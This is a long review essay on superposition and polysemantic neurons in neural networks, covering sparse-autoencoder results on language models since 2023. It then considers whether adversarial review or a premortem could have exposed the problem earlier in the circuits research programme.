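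### What would have remained unknown

A toy model could not have shown what share of a language model's neurons are polysemantic. In the absolute-value networks, the share ranged from none to all, depending on how rare the features were. Predicting the share for a real model would have required knowing how frequent and how important its features were. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues still listed both as open questions, along with whether superposition would eventually disappear if models became large enough.

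Even so, the toy results would have given experimental support to the argument that rare features make language models especially prone to superposition, and might have prompted someone to inspect a few dozen randomly chosen neurons in these models.

Elhage and colleagues could also remove superposition from their toy networks by penalising the total activation of the middle layer, but the networks then reconstructed their features less accurately. With this result, planners in 2020 would have had reason to think that networks without polysemantic neurons might perform worse. They could not have predicted how much worse, since that depends on the same two unknown quantities.

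The other remedy, unfolding a trained network, looks deceptively easy in a toy model because the researcher already knows the features and their number, both of which are unknown in a real model. Elhage and colleagues estimated that a large language model would require dictionary learning on a table with millions of columns, one per neuron, and billions of rows, one per token, with perhaps a thousand or more times as many directions to find as neurons. They called this a major engineering challenge, and toy networks with 5, 20 or 40 dimensions could not show how hard it would be.

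## Tests on large models since 2023: was superposition the right diagnosis?

If the warning about superposition was false, it would be unfair to fault the planners of 2020 for missing it. Since 2023, researchers have tested the claims about superposition's cause, extent and drawbacks on real language models, mainly by trying to separate the features that neurons mix.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

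Most of these attempts use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of a larger one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a typical version. The autoencoder receives x, the list of activations in one part of the model at one token. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each of many candidate features:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

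The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

The autoencoder learns the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c. Its middle layer is wide, with many more candidate features than x has numbers. Training minimises

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |dᵢ|

averaged over a large sample of activations. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises every active feature, so most strengths end up at zero. Without it, such a wide layer could copy x perfectly using meaningless directions. The length |dᵢ| is there because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

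Suppose an autoencoder has learned three directions, for car, dog and clock, in a two-neuron layer. When only a car is present, at strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the autoencoder's estimate of the car's strength and λ sets the size of the penalty on active features. The loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ at 0.2 the autoencoder estimates the car's strength as 0.9. Researchers call this error "shrinkage", and Templeton and colleagues believed it significantly harmed their results. Some later designs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features.

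Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several classic dictionary learning methods in *Towards Monosemanticity* before choosing a sparse autoencoder. They needed a method that could handle 8 billion examples. They also worried that an iterative solver might recover features that the language model cannot access, whereas the autoencoder's encoder is limited to a single pass, like the model's own layers.

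### Features that beat neurons

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single feed-forward layer of 512 neurons and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. They set aside 168 features that were never active in 100 million examples and 292 that were active less than once in a million.

One of the researchers then rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The 2022 count of interpretable neurons had relied on the strongest activations, where a neuron that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one. This time the team divided each activation range into 11 equal intervals and scored examples from each interval separately. The researcher rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, and the team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not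 guess what the neuron represented.

The sample was small and the rater was an author, but a larger automated test had a similar result. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron, then used the explanation to judge which tokens that feature or neuron would make more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

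One feature responded to Hebrew text. Its strongest correlation with any neuron was only 0.1, and the team found no neuron whose top examples included the main Hebrew characters. A researcher who inspected all 512 neurons in the usual way would have missed this feature. In 2021 Olah had warned that researchers could miss a feature in this way if no single neuron corresponded to it.

The autoencoder could have picked up patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. To check, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the resulting activations. This autoencoder found features for single tokens, but the team could make little sense of its other features. Training had therefore given the original model's activations a structure that the text alone did not explain.

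Templeton and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They took activations from the residual stream (the running sum to which every layer adds its output) halfway through the model. They trained dictionaries of three sizes and counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Features left |
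|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also in pictures, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When the team raised this feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in computer code. Raising it made Claude report an error in correct code, and lowering it made Claude predict the output of faulty code as if the code were correct. These experiments show that the model uses the feature directions, which rating their top examples could not establish.

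The same work gives the best available answer to Olah's question of whether polysemanticity fades in very large models. The team inspected 50 random neurons and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. For 82% of a random subset of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. Templeton and colleagues did not publish the share of neurons that were polysemantic, but polysemanticity clearly persisted in a commercial model.

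### Neurons that share phrases and neurons for French

Researchers use autoencoders to find features that nobody has specified. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead chose more than 100 features in advance. They trained simple classifiers to detect each one from at most k neurons, with k as low as one, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

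Some of the features were compound words, such as "social security", that the models process as two tokens but that mean something different from their parts. For each of 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from other phrases containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. But the sum of the activations of three neurons that responded to "social security" separated that phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Each neuron responds to its own set of other phrases, so few inputs besides "social security" strongly activate all three.

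Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. It is more direct evidence than a dictionary, because the researchers specified the feature beforehand and looked at the neurons themselves. Two-word phrases also suit superposition well, because only one can end at any given token, so no two have to be represented at once. But the experiment did not count the features in a layer, so the claim that they outnumber the neurons is an inference from the huge number of common phrases.

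In the middle layers, by contrast, the team found neurons that seemed to respond to only one thing, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. Fixing the French neuron at zero made the smallest model's predictions on French text 8% worse and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest model, removing one such neuron made predictions only 0.2% worse. The French neuron is a counterexample to the claim in Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the 2023 autoencoder results, that individual neurons have no consistent relationship to a network's behaviour.

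Even so, Gurnee and colleagues warned that nobody can yet prove that a neuron is monosemantic, because it might also respond to something very rare. They searched 10 billion tokens for the strongest activations of one phrase neuron, and 16 of the top 20 came from German words that began the same way. Someone who read only those 20 examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron did.

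Larger models did represent features with fewer neurons on average, which gives Olah's 2019 curve some support. But the effect varied by feature. Some features, such as facts about people, got a dedicated neuron only in larger models, while others hardly changed. A feature such as "all capital letters" might even split in a larger model into separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. Size therefore helps with particular features but doesn't make the neurons as a whole easy to read.

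### Why good features do not prove superposition

These results show that neurons are poor units for describing much of a language model, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. Barez and colleagues warn that neither polysemantic neurons nor interpretable dictionary features prove superposition. If features were merely rotated relative to the neurons, without superposition, an autoencoder could still recover their directions, and those directions would beat the neurons in every comparison described above.

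A count of features could settle the matter, but the count depends on the size of the dictionary. As dictionaries grow, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. One of the dictionaries for the one-layer model had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. These may be separate features or one feature combined with a hundred contexts. The 11.7 million features left in the largest dictionary for Claude are therefore not a reliable count of the features Claude represents. Counting still gives some support for superposition in the one-layer model, where 3,636 usable features share 512 neurons. About six in seven of those features would have to be redundant for each of the rest to have its own neuron.

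Bricken and colleagues also found a cause of polysemantic neurons other than superposition. They trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so features could not overlap, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this by the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Suppose four equally common features each predict a different token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 in a quarter of cases but must split its probability among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic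 neuron.

*Zoom In* expressed the hope that researchers might train networks without polysemantic neurons. Anthropic's team had expected such networks to exist but perform badly. After these experiments, the team concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model, because the usual way of scoring predictions favors networks with polysemantic neurons.

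### When a feature is not a direction

The superposition hypothesis also assumes that features are directions. Barez and colleagues cite a growing number of exceptions, including features that form curved surfaces and features spread over several interacting groups of dimensions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers by positions on circles. A circle takes up two dimensions, and an autoencoder limited to single directions would probably cut it into several arcs and represent each as a separate feature. Its dictionary would then overstate how many separate things the network represents.

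Some apparent exceptions have turned out not to be exceptions. Li and colleagues studied a network trained on the board game Othello and found that it did not seem to represent the pieces on the board as directions. They had tested whether each piece was black or white. Nanda and colleagues instead tested whether it belonged to the player about to move, and found directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues add that sparse coding can still help to find features with a more complicated shape. These exceptions call for a broader version of the hypothesis more than they refute it, but they make it harder to test the claim that a network has more features than dimensions.

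### Gaps and instability in the dictionaries

An auditor needs a complete and repeatable list of features, and the dictionaries don't provide one that is either complete or repeatable. The main dictionary for the one-layer model preserved 79% of the feed-forward layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and one with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues cautioned that the remainder probably contains a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point requires more features than the last. In Claude, the dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

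Small errors also add up over many layers. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders. These are related to the autoencoder, but they predict what feed-forward layers will output instead of copying their activations. The altered model chose the same next token as the original for only about half of the prompts.

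Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Common and clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary. This is a problem for auditors, because a dangerous feature may well be rare. Early work on word embeddings had suggested more consistent results, since Arora and colleagues found largely the same atoms each time they ran their algorithm.

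A feature can have a clear meaning and still be an unreliable detector. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with "s", which may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activates instead. A researcher who relied on the general feature would miss such cases and see no sign of the error.

Barez and colleagues also report that making dictionaries more accurate and sparser does not reliably improve results on practical tasks. They suggest that a classifier trained on labelled examples may be more reliable for a concept that researchers can already specify. Templeton and colleagues had seen an advantage for features when only a few examples were available. In most of their case studies, a direction computed from those examples failed to steer Claude as expected, even where the corresponding feature succeeded. A dictionary's main advantage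 is that it can reveal features nobody thought to look for, and gaps and missing rare features matter most for this use.

### An engineering problem or a scientific one

In 2023 Olah said that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem. Results in 2024 supported part of this claim. Autoencoders worked on a commercial model, and training them with more compute predictably lowered their loss. Elhage and colleagues had called dictionary learning on a large model a major engineering challenge in 2022, and two years later Anthropic had dictionaries with millions of features.

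Templeton and colleagues, who include Olah, nevertheless thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. With existing methods, finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude had. That was a severe engineering obstacle, but other obstacles were scientific. The team had no principled way to judge whether a dictionary was right, since the training loss measures accuracy and sparsity, not whether the model uses those features. They also suspected that many features are spread across several layers rather than contained in one. They found superposition useful as a theory but wrote that it "still isn't that tested".

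By 2025, Sharkey and colleagues were also questioning the choice of units, arguing that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. Attention heads are polysemantic too, and experiments that edit single layers suggest a layer is too coarse. Sharkey and colleagues list the lack of solid theoretical foundations for current decomposition methods among the field's open problems.

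Researchers writing in 2026 disagree about how settled the diagnosis is. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write that there is now ample evidence of superposition in trained systems, citing word embeddings and autoencoders on language models. Barez and colleagues regard it as unproven in large language models. Their caution seems better justified, because interpretable dictionary features could also have other explanations. The three neurons for "social security" are harder to explain without superposition, but they concern one type of feature, mostly in early layers.

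Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present a dictionary as one workable approximation, since several dictionaries may describe the same activations equally well. They also treat superposition as something designers can limit, because it depends on what an architecture allows. In 2026, Miller and colleagues retrained a language model together with its autoencoder and pushed the feature directions towards right angles to one another, which makes the features easier to recover reliably. This revives the 2020 hope that training could make networks easier to read, but no longer requires each feature to have its own neuron. The problem is smaller than in 2022 and researchers now define it differently, but they have not solved it.

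### Which early warnings proved right

The warnings against treating single neurons as the units of analysis have held up best. Olah's feature between the neurons exists, and so do the misleading top examples that Bolukbasi and colleagues described in 2021. Olah's suggestion that larger models would also have more things to represent fits what researchers later saw in Claude. Some warnings were older. Sharkey and colleagues cite theoretical work by Hinton from 1981, which suggested that representations need not line up with single neurons, and studies of biological brains from 2007 to 2014, which found neurons that respond to several kinds of feature.

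The 2016 work on sparse directions also looks better in retrospect. Templeton and colleagues trace the modern idea of superposition to Arora and colleagues and to Goh, and say that many early papers on dictionary learning anticipated it in different words. Dictionary learning, in a simpler and much larger form, became the field's main tool. But Templeton and colleagues wrote this history in 2024, when it was already known which line of work had lasted.

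Specialists still dispute whether superposition causes most polysemantic neurons, so it would be wrong to blame the planners of 2020 for not being certain of it. The case against relying on neurons is stronger because it does not depend on the cause. A plan that measured progress by the number of neurons explained would have run into trouble whether neurons are polysemantic because of superposition, rotation or the way training scores predictions.

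The evidence on whether dictionary learning is computationally feasible is mixed. Tillmann proved in 2015 that finding the best dictionary is intractable in the worst case. Yet researchers found millions of usable features within two years of the toy models, so a prediction that dictionary learning would fail on large models would have been wrong. Researchers still do not have the complete list of features that Olah's audits would require, and they do not know whether more computing power would be enough to produce it.

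## Would adversarial review or a premortem have helped?

Outsiders had several chances before 2022 to question the plan's reliance on neurons, and some of them left a record of what they thought.

### What outside readers said

Neuroscientists heard the plan early. Olah presented the ideas of *Zoom In* in a keynote at VISxAI 2019, a workshop on visualization and AI, and informally at several research centres, including the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. Olah and colleagues thank neuroscientists in their acknowledgements for "hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses in our work". Brian Wandell challenged them in 2019 for not using tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response against a property such as orientation, and stressed the importance of studying families of neurons. This advice improved the evidence about neurons the team had already chosen to study, such as the curve detectors,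 but could not show how typical those neurons were.

They also thank Bruno Olshausen for comments and support, but don't record what he said. Olshausen had recently applied sparse coding to word embeddings, and few people were better placed to suggest applying it to a layer of neurons. If he suggested this, they did not include it in the published plan.

The discussion under evhub's 2019 post is better documented. Much of it was about whether interpretability would speed up the development of dangerous systems, and whether people could safely learn from a model's internals without letting the model act. Nobody mentioned polysemantic neurons. Olah was used to hearing that his approach might fail on large models, language models or models that plan, but not how it would fail. He replied that in 2013 nobody had expected so much progress on vision models, and that critics risked changing their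 standard after it had been met. This was a fair answer to general doubt, but it would not have answered someone who asked what he would do if most neurons in a language model responded to several unrelated things.

Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year later, after *Zoom In* had appeared. He thought the strongest argument against the work was that understanding powerful systems might be infeasible, and he did not expect manual inspection of every weight and neuron to scale. He also wrote that a network may use concepts that are easy to understand but hard to recover from the parts people can examine, just as neuroscientists struggle to recover a person's concepts from the wiring of the brain. Polysemantic neurons can cause this problem, but Filan did not mention them, although he cited the circuits work that described them. He also asked how well the auditors had done in Olah's auditing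 game. An answer could have shown whether polysemantic neurons were already causing auditors to miss things.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, an October 2020 critique by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, challenged the importance of class-selective neurons but did not address how many features a neuron represents.

In August 2021 Open Philanthropy invited comments on a draft of its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. It had detailed documents ready for only two of the research directions, and interpretability was not one of them. The draft had one paragraph on interpretability and a placeholder for the link to the details. That paragraph listed neurons that respond to several unrelated features as a possible topic, but the replies posted under the invitation were about other matters, such as whether the foundation would fund work on systems that don't use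 deep learning. The final request kept the paragraph unchanged. Olah's full text on interpretability, with its section on polysemanticity, appeared on 29 October, and the comments under it were mostly about abilities that emerge suddenly as models grow.

The most direct challenge came a week later from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021), he predicted that neurons in powerful systems would often be "incredibly polysemantic". He thought the word might stop making sense, as it would for a transistor in a computer. He would also have guessed that existing models were quite polysemantic, but an experiment on curve detectors had made him think he was mistaken. Olah's team had set these neurons' activations to zero, which lowered the network's accuracy by 3.3%. Replacing the neurons with a handwritten curve-detection algorithm recovered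 half of the lost accuracy.

Christiano listed reasons for caution. The sample was so small that the result could be noise. Setting neurons to zero might do so much damage that even a crude substitute would recover half the loss. Curve detectors might be among the easiest neurons to replace, and a randomly chosen neuron could be much harder. The last reason matters most here, because the team had picked curve detectors as good examples. The experiment therefore supported the team's account of those neurons but was weak evidence against his general expectation.

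He also doubted Olah's 2019 prediction that stronger models would be easier to interpret. He feared that as models grew, their most interpretable parts would become easier to understand while the least interpretable parts became harder, and that researchers would move on to larger models too soon. This was a good forecast, but he described it as off-the-cuff and said he had almost no first-hand experience of interpretability. It also came 20 months after *Zoom In*, too late to affect most of the work discussed here.

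### What the premortem experiments measured

A premortem is a more deliberate way to get this kind of criticism. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) argued that projects often fail because people are reluctant to voice their reservations during planning. In his method, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including any they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until all the reasons are recorded, and the project manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

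In *The premortem*, Collins calls the research on premortems thin. The only experiment Klein cited was a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. In it, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein described this as a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", but Collins points out that the study did not assess the quality of the reasons.

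Listing more ways a project could fail doesn't necessarily make a team more likely to work on the right problem. Suppose there are 50 equally plausible problems, only one of which will occur. A team that lists ten at random has a 20% chance of including the right one, and a team that lists 13 has a 26% chance. But if each team then picks one problem from its list at random to work on, both have a 2% chance of picking the right one. The longer list helps only if the team can deal with many of the problems or tell which is most serious.

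Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) divided 178 university students among five conditions and asked them to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 influenza outbreak. According to Collins, a premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

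A newer trial found a similar drop in confidence. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to evaluate a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by requiring users to change their passwords within five days. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The reported effect size was 0.81 standard deviations, large by the usual conventions. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly.

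Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already overconfident, and neither experiment compared the students' ratings with how a plan turned out. Asking for more reasons may not produce more doubt. Sanna and Schwarz had students list either three or 12 thoughts about success or failure before a real exam (*Integrating Temporal Biases*, 2004). The effect depended on both the content of the thoughts and how easily they came to mind.

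The best evidence that premortems find good reasons why a plan might fail comes from a 2016 experiment by Darren Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. A panel of senior academics scored every risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method the team had used. Teams that did a premortem found significantly more risks that scored well on both than teams that brainstormed. The scenario was based on a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at finding serious risks that its planners had missed. The experiment compared only about 17 to 25 teams, but it measured the quality of the reasons directly.

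Evidence from real projects is less controlled. EFCOG, an association of contractors for United States energy facilities, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded in favour of the method. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members during a year-long project. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 ways to address them. Teams often worried that their game was too complex, but surprisingly few scaled back their designs.

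This last result resembles what happened with the circuits programme. *Zoom In* had already done part of a premortem by naming polysemantic neurons as a major challenge and suggesting two remedies. Another session might have produced a list of 18 dangers that included polysemanticity, but none of these experiments tested whether a premortem helps people rank dangers they already know about. The 2010 result even suggests a risk, because thinking of solutions restored confidence. A team could have listed "unfold the network" as a solution and felt reassured, although nobody knew how to do it.

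A premortem might have helped more if it had included people from other groups. Klein designed the method to draw out knowledge that people would otherwise keep to themselves. It might have brought out the unpublished trouble with feed-forward neurons that some researchers later mentioned to Anthropic's team, but it is unclear whether any of them had run into it by 2020.

### What a reviewer could have asked in 2020

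*Zoom In* already described the problem of polysemantic neurons, but a reviewer could have asked how common they were. Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, so it would have taken little extra effort to draw a random sample and report what share had a single clear explanation. The answer for an image classifier would probably not have alarmed anyone, since Mu and Andreas found three months later that 31% of the neurons they examined were polysemantic.

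Asking the same question about a language model would have revealed more, and critics had already given a reason to ask it when they told Olah that his approach might fail on language. None of them seems to have predicted that mixed neurons would be the cause. But a count in a language model in 2020 would probably have found that about two thirds of neurons had no clear explanation, as Anthropic's count did in 2022.

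A reviewer could also have asked what result would make the team stop relying on neurons. Olah and colleagues argued that their claims about circuits were falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. That is a good test of one circuit, but it doesn't show whether most neurons are understandable. Finding many polysemantic neurons would not have refuted their definition of features as directions either, since they could always look for better directions. So the reviewer would have needed to ask when the team would stop inspecting neurons one by one and start searching for other directions.

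For example, the team could have agreed in advance to switch approaches if more than half of 60 randomly chosen neurons had no clear explanation. If the true share of such neurons is 65%, as counted in the language model, the sample would fail to trigger the switch only about 1% of the time. If the true share is 31%, as counted in the image classifier, it would trigger the switch less than 0.1% of the time. The team would therefore almost certainly have continued to study neurons in the image classifier and changed its approach for the language model. However, the two counts used different standards, and it is easier to choose a useful threshold now that both figures exist. A team in 2020 might reasonably have set the threshold at 80%, and the language model would then almost certainly not have triggered the switch.

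Finally, the reviewer could have asked for the easiest test to run that might change the plan. Several were possible, and they would have answered different questions.

| Possible test in 2020 | Likely effort | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 60 random neurons in a language model | About two hours of judging, once the examples are ready | How common unclear neurons are |
| Train a toy model with known features | An afternoon to a few weeks | Whether training can produce superposition |
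| Apply dictionary learning to a layer of neurons | A few days of computing, plus judging | Whether other directions are clearer than neurons |
| Replace a random neuron with a handwritten function | Unknown, probably much more than for a curve detector | Whether researchers fully understand a typical neuron |

Counting was the best first step because it took the least work and addressed the claim the plan had the least evidence for. A bad result would have given the team a reason to try the toy model and dictionary learning next, though it could not have shown that superposition was the cause.

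The reviewer should also have asked how the team would unfold a network and how much work that would take. These questions would have made it harder for the team to be reassured by a solution it only hoped to find.

### The case for starting with clean neurons

Research on clean neurons also helped expose the problem. To trace the car circuit, the team first had to know what its individual neurons detected. They could not have traced it if they had refused to study individual neurons because those neurons might be polysemantic.

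Learning to explain neurons through their weights took time. Olah began trying in 2018. Gabriel Goh then found the first recurring pattern in the circuits and worked out the mechanisms behind several neurons, and Nick Cammarata later studied much larger circuits. If a critic had persuaded them to give up on neurons in 2018, the field might have lost its best early evidence of superposition in a real network.

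The alternatives were not obviously better at the time. In the 2019 discussion, Olah described very small networks and dimensionality reduction, which summarises many activations with a few numbers, as dead ends he had hit. He had since found neurons whose behaviour he could explain and check, so it made sense to learn as much as possible from them.

Even Christiano, the outside reader who most expected polysemantic neurons, supported this approach. He wanted researchers to understand small parts of networks in great detail and not worry much about scaling yet, because they had deeply understood almost nothing beyond low-level vision. He recommended that newcomers finish the work on curve detectors before trying another neuron of similar complexity. If neurons turned out to be hopelessly mixed, he thought researchers could still try to write algorithms they fully understood that performed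 as well as the network. If Christiano had done an adversarial review in 2020, he would therefore probably have endorsed the plan, with a warning about neurons in more powerful models.

This defence justifies the order in which the team worked, but not the lack of a count. Judging 60 random neurons would have delayed the study of curve detectors by a day or two at most. The focus on clean neurons was also misleading, because the success with curve detectors led Christiano to doubt an expectation that later evidence supported. A random sample would have been a useful check on that impression.

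The defence is also weaker for the period after March 2020. By then the team had found the car circuit and published the superposition hypothesis, so they no longer needed to study more clean neurons to reveal the problem. The first count of interpretable neurons in language models came 27 months later. A good reviewer might have brought it forward by as much as two years. It is harder to say how much sooner researchers would then have had working sparse autoencoders, because a count would have shown that they needed better directions but not how to find them.
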